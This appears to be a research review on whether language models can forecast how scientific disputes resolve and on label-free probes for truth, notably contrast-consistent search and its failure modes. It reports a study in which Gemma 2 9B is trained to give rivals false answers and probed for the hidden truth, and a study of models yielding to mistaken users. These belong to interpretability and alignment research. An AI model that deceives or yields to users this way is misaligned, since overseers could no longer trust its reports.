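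Other experiments suggest that models draw on patterns in neuroscience itself. *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024) reports that small models can reach the level of experts after training on neuroscience text alone. Those models would have had little chance to learn how scientific disputes end in general. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled on BrainBench, and concludes that language models learn patterns of many kinds. Some of those patterns are facts about brains, such as what usually happens when researchers silence a certain type of cell.

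Later tests have been harder. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to predict the outcomes of 405 physics, chemistry and biology experiments reported in papers published after March 2025. Each question described the set-up and the measurements, and the models could not search the web. The answers were multiple choice, numbers, or explanations that another model graded. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts in the relevant subfields got about 20%. Multiple-choice questions with three or four options made up 40% of the test, so guessing on those alone would give roughly 10 to 13% overall if each had one right answer.

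The experts were much better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. They got about 5% right when they thought a prediction was impossible without running the experiment, and about 80% when they thought it was very feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how feasible they rated the prediction. The models were more accurate on questions that the experts considered feasible, but their own ratings did not identify those questions.

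The models also had trouble using facts they had learned. Adding background facts selected by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Most models did better when this background included facts they had already shown they could recall, but most did worse when they wrote their own background first. So a model can make a wrong forecast even when it has learned the relevant fact.

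Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on questions about 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. In one task, the models predicted whether researchers would achieve a certain result by a certain date. Some of the results had been altered to ones that had not occurred. None of the models did much better than chance on this task. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scored 49.1% on advances from after its training text ended, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. But when asked which of four technical approaches would lead to an advance, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79.2% of the time.

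GPT-5.4 got both versions of one question wrong. When asked whether a new kind of drug would strengthen the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without added effects on breathing and the heart, it answered "no" because such a specific finding had a low base rate. For an altered version in which the drug did not strengthen or prolong pain relief, it answered "yes" because so much research was under way. Both answers relied on how research usually goes and included little about the receptor the drug acts on.

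The yes-or-no scores are still weak evidence about foresight. GPT-5.4 scored only 1.2 points higher on advances from before its cutoff than on later ones, although its training text could have included reports of the earlier advances. Its failure on the later ones may therefore have more to do with the questions than with the difficulty of prediction. As with the retracted papers, the model may have stored information that the questions did not bring out.

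People can do better than a language model on this kind of question, at least when it concerns AI research. Wu and colleagues gave human participants and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the same evidence about 100 advances in AI. The people got 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions right and GPT-4o got 52.5%. The participants answered after the events had happened. They had to skip any they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised.

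Forecasts are often better when past results form a regular series. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had GPT-5 predict 79 test scores of AI systems from descriptions of the experiments, as soon as the papers reporting them appeared. GPT-5's average error was 15.0 points, against 25.5 for always guessing the mean. A model can do this by knowing how hard similar tests have been, without understanding why a particular system succeeds.

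### Predicting which studies will replicate

Replications come closer to verdicts because each tests a published claim. The Center for Open Science, an American non-profit, coordinated much of a large project on the social and behavioural sciences. Its *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 49% of 164 papers replicated. Two methods of collecting human forecasts correctly predicted 76% and 78% of replication outcomes, while none of three automated methods was consistently effective.

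The organisation also ran a public contest. According to its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), ten teams received hundreds of past replication outcomes for training and then estimated the probability that each of 132 new claims would replicate. The Brier score is the average of (p − outcome)², where p is the estimated probability and the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. Answering 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.25, and every team scored worse than that.

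For the second round, the teams could also train on the outcomes of the first. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a summary of both rounds, reports that nearly all the models now beat 0.25. The median ROC-AUC, the probability that a claim that replicated gets a higher score than one that didn't, rose from 0.53 to 0.66. The better models must have distinguished some sound claims from unsound ones, because learning only that about half of such claims fail would have shifted every score by the same amount, leaving their order and the ROC-AUC unchanged.

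They could have done so without understanding much psychology. The teams received the size of each effect and its p-value, a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) tested a simple measure of statistical power on 70 studies and found it a cheap alternative to markets in which researchers bet on replications. Results that barely reach significance in small samples often fail to replicate, whatever their subject. This is evidence about a claim, but it concerns the strength of the study, not the psychological mechanism.

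A paper's writing style can also influence the forecast of whether its finding will replicate. In *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) re-examined a model that other researchers had trained on the text of 388 replicated studies. They found that some papers appeared in the training data more than once, and that the model's predictions correlated with language style, which does not cause a finding to replicate. Such a model might give a low score to a clumsily written paper with a sound result.

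Another approach is to have models predict a study's data instead of judging the paper. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had four models answer questionnaires as if they were participants, then checked whether the original effect appeared. Their F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses, ranged from 55% to 77%. These results aren't yet impressive, because there were only 14 studies and nine of them had replicated. If F1 was calculated for successful replications, always predicting success would have scored 78%. Still, a larger version would be a better test of whether a model represents how people behave, because the paper's style and reputation would have less influence on the answer.

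### Models that stop at a past date

A model trained only on old text cannot contain a memorized record of how disputes were settled after that text was written. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes such models for Polish from before 1918 and surveys earlier models of this kind. Ranke-4B has versions whose training text ends at dates from 1913 to 1946. TypewriterLM has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, built so that financial forecasts can't draw on later information.

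Researchers first have to check that the training text includes nothing written after the cutoff date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used TypewriterLM and similar models to measure the surprisal, or improbability, of descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Surprisal began to rise around each model's cutoff date and was higher afterwards. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which applied a similar test to a model of classical Chinese, found that surprisal rose gradually, starting before the cutoff. Models of older text showed a rise whether or not their training text stopped in 1840, so a rise does not prove that later text was excluded.

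These checks don't test whether a model can predict an outcome, since a model could represent the politics of its time quite well and still fail to predict a war. A scientific dispute would be more informative if the decisive evidence had already been published. Text up to April 1989, for example, would include the relapse results for ulcers and the first reports of cold fusion, in which two chemists claimed to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Both claims contradicted what most specialists believed, but later research supported only the one about ulcers.

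A model would assign both claims a low probability if it had learned that specialists usually win, or a high probability if it had learned from stories of vindicated outsiders. If its probabilities depended on the evidence, it should rate the claim about bacteria as more likely than cold fusion. Researchers would need dozens of such pairs, matched for the standing of the people involved and the tone of the debate, and chosen without favouring the disputes that historians like to retell.

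Success on such a test would be strong evidence of inference. Failure would be weaker evidence against it, because TypewriterLM trained on under 0.4% as much text as Llama 3.1 and might simply have learned too little to pass.

### The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses

Mathematics is a cleaner case because a proof can settle a question without new observations. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes time proportional to n². The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the classic methods take time proportional to n³. After decades of work, researchers had found only improvements too small to lower either exponent, and they built a large theory on the hypotheses that no algorithm could lower them.

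*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with algorithms that take time proportional to n^1.9992 and n^2.9995. Claude discovered the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had set an internal research version to work on open problems in cryptography, which included verifying and improving some methods that depend on a related problem being hard. It instead found a fast algorithm for that problem, in a session that produced 16 million tokens of output without human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result, and Claude checked the main theorems in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof.

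Researchers had leaned the other way for understandable reasons. They had shown that a faster algorithm for a certain problem about triangles in networks would make both problems easier, and many came to regard this triangle problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field. A few results suggested that 3SUM had exploitable structure. For instance, it can be solved for n numbers with about n comparisons between their sums, ignoring logarithmic factors and other computation. But nobody had turned this into a faster algorithm for an ordinary computer.

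A model that gave the hypotheses a probability of 95% would therefore have predicted the literature well. Its estimate might have been reasonable on the evidence it could easily use, since frequency, dates and expert opinion all supported the hypotheses. Yet the main ideas behind the refutation had been in print for over forty years. The algorithm adapts a method for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. The new step is to skip the calculations that contribute only to unwanted entries of the result. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. A sufficiently capable reader could have worked out the answer from published work, whereas settling the ulcer dispute required a trial.

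Soon afterwards, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published on October 27, 2026, refuted another famous hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain form, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of variables. This result was also discovered by an internal Claude model, and the proof has a Lean version. A model trained on both papers might learn from the way these questions were settled to doubt every hardness hypothesis more, including those that are true.

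### Prediction, later training and reasoning

Training to predict verdicts can't have taught Claude that the 3SUM hypothesis was false, because no verdict had been published. It is also unlikely to have taught Claude to search for the proof. When a model in pretraining reaches the words "the 3SUM hypothesis is", it has to predict the next token after one pass through the network, without first writing 16 million tokens of attempted proofs.

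Later training can reward work of that kind. Developers can give a model problems with checkable answers, let it write at length and reward it if the final answer is correct. This favours trying an approach, noticing that it fails and trying another. In mathematics, the check doesn't depend on what experts believe, so a model can earn a reward for contradicting them.

Pretraining probably supplied much of the material, including the work of Coppersmith and Schönhage, but the right combination was still hard to find. In a later experiment, two public Claude models refuted a related conjecture in under half an hour when given Coppersmith's paper and some researchers' unpublished notes on the approach. Without the notes, both failed in three attempts. The internal model had no such notes in its instructions, so its longer search or greater ability must have made up for the lack of them.

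A model's expectations from text can even keep it from attempting a hard problem. Willison (2026) quotes a prompt that Anthropic researchers wrote while using Claude to look for weaknesses in encryption methods, in which they complained that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". One would expect this from a model that has read many statements that a problem is hard. The researchers had to press Claude to continue, and it then found flaws.

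For forecasts that need no long proof, later training has mixed effects. On BrainBench, models trained to chat did worse than their base models. Luo and colleagues suspect that training for conversation interferes with scientific inference. Training on past outcomes can help. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) asked models which of two research ideas had worked better. Before this training, models with 8 billion parameters scored below chance under a rule that required the same answer when the ideas swapped places. Afterwards, they did about as well as GPT-5 or better on results from 2024 onwards in fields outside the training data. The pretraining text for Llama 3.1, one of the models tested, ended before those results came out.

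Pretraining had apparently given these models information that they could use only after training on the question itself. That training could have taught them to judge ideas on their merits or to recognise the kind of idea that tends to win, and a higher score could come from either. The 3SUM proof is different because anyone can check that each step is correct, regardless of how Claude found it.

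## Finding truth in a model on claims nobody has checked

Few claims come with a proof that a program can check. If a chemist asks a model whether an untested compound is toxic, the model's training text contains no established answer, so the chemist has to rely on whatever else the model bases its answer on.

A model could still answer using any of several things it may have learned. It could use a representation of truth, if it knows enough chemistry, or an estimate of what experts will eventually agree on. The contradiction pattern carries over most easily, because it depends only on the claim's wording, topic and source.

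Settled claims rarely show whether a model's internal state represents truth or expert acceptance, because both fit the experts' labels equally well. Label-free methods instead look for a state that has the properties truth must have, regardless of what anyone believes.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the best-known of these methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. It works in five steps:

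1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Give both versions to the model and record its internal state at the last token.
3. Subtract the average state of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
4. Train a probe to turn each state into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that this version is true. The probe never sees a correct answer. Training only makes its two numbers for each question opposite and confident.
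5. To answer a question, average the probability of "Yes" with one minus the probability of "No".

If p₊ is the probe's number for the "Yes" version and p₋ its number for the "No" version, the loss for the pair is

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. The second term keeps the probe from giving 0.5 to every answer, which would produce a loss of 0.25 per question. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and the combined probability of "Yes" is 0.85.

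The method sorts answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment of "true" and "false" to the groups gave the higher accuracy in their tests. They also describe a way to choose without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them must be false, so the claim that both are true is also false. The group that contains this claim is therefore the false one.

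Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put absurd answers at the start of the prompt, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, the absurd answers had little effect on most of the other models, and correct answers in the same position had similar effects, so the model whose accuracy fell may not have been imitating falsehoods.

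The questions were about film reviews, topics, short passages and common sense, and people had already answered all of them. Burns and colleagues also say the method works only if the model can evaluate whether a claim is true and actually does so while processing it.

### Why other features pass the same test

A state that represents truth gives 1 to "cats are mammals" and 0 to its denial, for a loss of zero. A state that represents "experts will agree" gives the same two numbers, and so does one that represents "not the sort of claim that gets contradicted", because people would contradict the denial but not the claim.

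The test rules out a state for "experts accept this today", because that state gives 0 to both versions of an open question, for a loss of 1. It doesn't rule out a state for the eventual consensus, which can give 0.8 to one version and 0.2 to the other, as an uncertain truth state would. The contradiction pattern might rate both versions as likely to attract a denial, but a state for which version is less likely to attract one always gives opposite answers.

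On hard questions, the confidence term in CCS can even favour the wrong candidate, because it gives a lower loss to a confident feature than to a properly uncertain one. Suppose the evidence on an untested drug supports only a 60% probability that it works. A truth state that gives 0.6 to the claim and 0.4 to its negation has a loss of 0.16. If the claim sounds like quackery, the contradiction pattern might give 0.05 and 0.95, for a loss of 0.0025.

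Combining statements doesn't tell the candidates apart either, because experts who accept one statement and reject another will also reject the claim that both are true, as logic requires.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem is much more general. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that gives h to the "Yes" version and 1 − h to the "No" version has a loss of

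(h − h)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

A probe with zero loss exists for each of the 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to answer 600 yes-or-no questions. A second theorem covers imperfect probes, using a slightly corrected loss. Replacing both of the probe's numbers for a question with one minus those numbers changes its answer and leaves the loss the same.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. For example, a simple probe may be unable to detect from the model's state whether a question has an even number of letters. The feature CCS finds depends on which features are prominent in the model's internal states, and the loss gives no reason to expect it to be truth.

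### An inserted word and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features CCS finds in practice. In one experiment, they gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and used CCS to classify each review as positive or negative. When they ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

Two simpler label-free methods now separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the states vary most, and the other sorted the states into two clusters. CCS's results depended on the probe's random starting values, but it separated the two sets of prompts perfectly in many of the 50 runs.

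A probe can pass a test that demands opposite answers by tracking an inserted word, even though both versions of a review end with the same word. It can accept "positive" when the word is "Banana" and "negative" when it is "Shed", so its answers to the two versions are always opposite. Subtracting the averages removes the effect of the label alone, but not the effect of this combination of label and word.

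In a more realistic experiment, the prompt described a woman called Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion of each one, again chosen at random. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might only have detected whether the last word of the prompt matched the word in Alice's opinion, so the result doesn't prove that the methods had found a representation of her beliefs.

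In another experiment, the model had to identify the topic of a text after seeing examples of Alice's answers. She answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text, so there was no such word to match. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given about companies, and most still did well on other topics. The two simpler methods stayed accurate.

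Label-free methods can also be unreliable when nobody inserts a distraction. On questions about common misconceptions, Chinchilla's probes became more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally and avoid myths. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such an instruction should make no difference to a method that detects knowledge. But it might have caused the model to evaluate the claims when it otherwise would not have, and one of the conditions Burns and colleagues set is that the model evaluates them.

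Requiring opposite answers seems to contribute little to the method's success. In Burns and colleagues' tests, PCA on the differences between paired states scored 70.1%, about one percentage point less than CCS.

### Truth against political leaning

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested more methods on text that already contained a competing feature, political stance. They used LIAR, a collection of about 12,800 short political statements rated by PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two were uncorrelated. In the prompt, they asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B whether the statement was factually correct.

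| Method | How it judges a statement | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Compares the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" | None |
| Random examples | Asks after showing examples with random labels | None |
| Bootstrapped examples | Asks after showing examples that the model labelled itself, over several rounds | None |
| Random probe | Uses a randomly chosen direction | None |
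| CCS | Looks for opposite and confident answers | None |
| PCA probe | Uses the direction along which paired versions differ most | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Learns from statements about which of two numbers is larger | Easy ones |
| CCS with easy examples | Combines the losses of CCS and the easy-to-hard probe | Easy ones |
| Ensembles of random or PCA probes | Adds up the scores of 128 or 256 probes | None or easy ones |

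When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method followed political stance, as it should. When the prompt asked about facts, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes agreed better with the political labels than with the factual ones. An ensemble weights its probes either by whether they agree with the other probes or by how well they perform on the number comparisons. This weighting may have kept the most prominent direction from determining the result by itself.

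But the exception did not hold on another dataset, of comments from news sites. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could identify sexually explicit comments when toxicity was a competing feature. The ensembles of PCA probes failed too, and only the bootstrapped examples did not follow toxicity. Someone without labels would not have noticed the failure or known which method to trust on each dataset.

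Success on LIAR would also be ambiguous, because its factual labels are PolitiFact's ratings of statements it chose to check. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) warns that this selection can help a model classify the statements in ways that won't generalise. Llama 3.1 8B may also lack the information needed to classify many of the statements.

Canavan and colleagues also added distractions to school mathematics problems. When the prompt included a professor's opinion about the answer, chosen at random to be right or wrong, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Altering the punctuation of one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and altering its tense by less than 2. An authority's opinion therefore affected these methods more than style did, which is a bad sign for using them to tell truth apart from expert consensus.

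Questions that no expert can answer might help separate a model's own estimate of the truth from its representation of what experts would say. The representation of expert opinion should be undecided on these questions, while the model's own estimate might be confident. This works only if confidence means that the model has an answer. Canavan and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 70B by mixing mathematics with statements of political values, which have no factual answer. All the methods they tested were about as confident on the values as on the mathematics. According to their own summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the method with bootstrapped examples ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct.

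Farquhar and colleagues also object that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Many of these sets of beliefs would be consistent and confident, so even a method that listed all the candidates might leave researchers with too many to choose from.

### When a method misses a truth feature

None of this shows that the models lacked a representation of truth. In the banana experiment, plots of Chinchilla's internal states still separated positive from negative reviews, though less prominently than they separated the two words. Probes trained with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so the information was present, but the label-free methods had picked out something else.

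Even a probe trained with labels can miss a fact that the model has stored, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing this way until it gave every rival a false answer. A probe trained to read the secret number in conversations with allies then scored 0.006 in conversations with rivals (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

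The first probe could have learned either the secret number or the number the model should report, because the two are always the same in conversations with an ally. Its result therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, it scored 1.000, which shows that the information was still there. But the second probe also had more examples, and it may only have read a copy of a number stated in the prompt, so its score doesn't show that the model believed the information.

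Every probe trained on settled claims has the same ambiguity, and adding more such claims won't remove it. Removing it requires training or test examples on which the candidates give different answers.

A probe may also follow the answer the model has settled on. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a truthfulness probe on the first turn of a conversation and kept it unchanged while the user replied. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. If a model gives in to a user who is wrong, such a probe might rate the user's claim as true.

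A direction found on one kind of claim may also not work on another. Burns and colleagues found that a CCS probe trained on product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on their other datasets. But *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that the truth directions for different types of task are nearly at right angles, and that this explains why probes often fail to transfer. If so, a probe that identifies true claims in arithmetic may not do so in medicine.

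### Tests that could separate the candidates

A useful test needs claims whose label depends on whether we go by truth, expert acceptance or the contradiction pattern. The table shows the labels we would expect from an internal state that tracks each one.

| Test claim | Truth | Expert acceptance | Contradiction pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true claim that popular articles debunk but specialists accept | True | True | False |
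| A true claim that specialists of the time reject | True | False | False |
| A wrong calculation in a respected paper that nobody has noticed | False | True | True |
| An unlikely-sounding result that researchers confirm after training | True, if the model can infer it | False now, true later | False |

The iron content of spinach, which some debunkers understated, is an example of the first kind. For the second kind, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) offer a good template in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They wrote statements for 15 historical characters and types of people, and sorted them by whether each was true and whether people of the time would have believed it. One category held falsehoods that people once believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. Another held truths that the character's contemporaries would probably have rejected.

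Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer as each character and read its internal states with a probe, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Falsehoods that the character would have believed scored 0.43 after training, but training had raised them by only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above the average falsehood. They may have been subtler than the average falsehood, or the probe may respond partly to what people have believed. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that such probes might track how coherent or likely a statement is.

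Their model could recall from modern textbooks which old beliefs were wrong, so a model trained only on old text would give a cleaner test. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model whose developers want to find out whether such models can anticipate later discoveries. In text from before 1930, most geologists reject the true claim that continents move. A probe for truth might rate that claim above theories that were rejected then and still are, while a probe for consensus would not. However, Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey* reports that talkie can state that Franklin D. Roosevelt became president in 1933, so some later text must have got into its training data. *A Language Model from 1913* adds that even a correct answer about an event before the cutoff can come from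 a modern account of it.

Calculation errors separate truth from consensus most cleanly, because the right answer doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Suppose a paper reports that 17 of 40 patients recovered, or 47.5%, when the correct figure is 42.5%. A program could search thousands of papers for such mismatches, and researchers could use them as test claims before anyone publishes a correction. They would pair each error with a matching sentence that gives the right percentage. Because the wording, topic and source would be the same in both, only a model that does the calculation could tell them apart. The result might hold only for arithmetic, though, so researchers would need similar errors in other subjects, such as chemical equations that don't balance.

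Questions that resolve after training can cover many more subjects. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers had a language model write several forecasting questions from each news article, then tested other models on events from after their training text ended. CCS would need each correct answer paired with a plausible wrong one. Most news follows expectations, so the test should give extra weight to outcomes that surprised people. The test would separate truth from what people believed at the time, but not from the eventual consensus, because the later reports that settle each question record what people came to accept.

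*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) identifies another way such tests can go wrong. If the old questions are easy and the new ones come from after the cutoff, the model gets most of the old ones right and most of the new ones wrong. A probe that seems to detect correct answers may then only detect that a question mentions 2025. The researchers added obscure older questions that the model also gets wrong, and trained a simple classifier on features of the question's text, such as its year, subject, length and keywords. A probe counts as evidence of something inside the model only if it clearly beats that classifier.

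Models with different training cutoffs could show when a state changes. *SciTBERT* (2026) presents models of scientific and technological text for every year from 2013 to 2025, each trained from scratch on documents available by the end of that year. The arsenic-life paper would be a good test, because critics had made their case by 2012 but *Science* didn't retract the paper until 2025. A state that follows the evidence should indicate doubt about the paper's claim in every model, while a state that follows retractions should change only in the 2025 model.

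One paper would prove little. Comparing the models is also difficult because each has its own internal states, so researchers would have to train a new probe for each year's model. In one of Jayabahu's tests, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 on the same conversations where an existing probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect on the ordinary examples. A jump between the 2024 and 2025 models could therefore come from the change of probe. Researchers could guard against this by training several probes for each year and including claims whose standing did not change.
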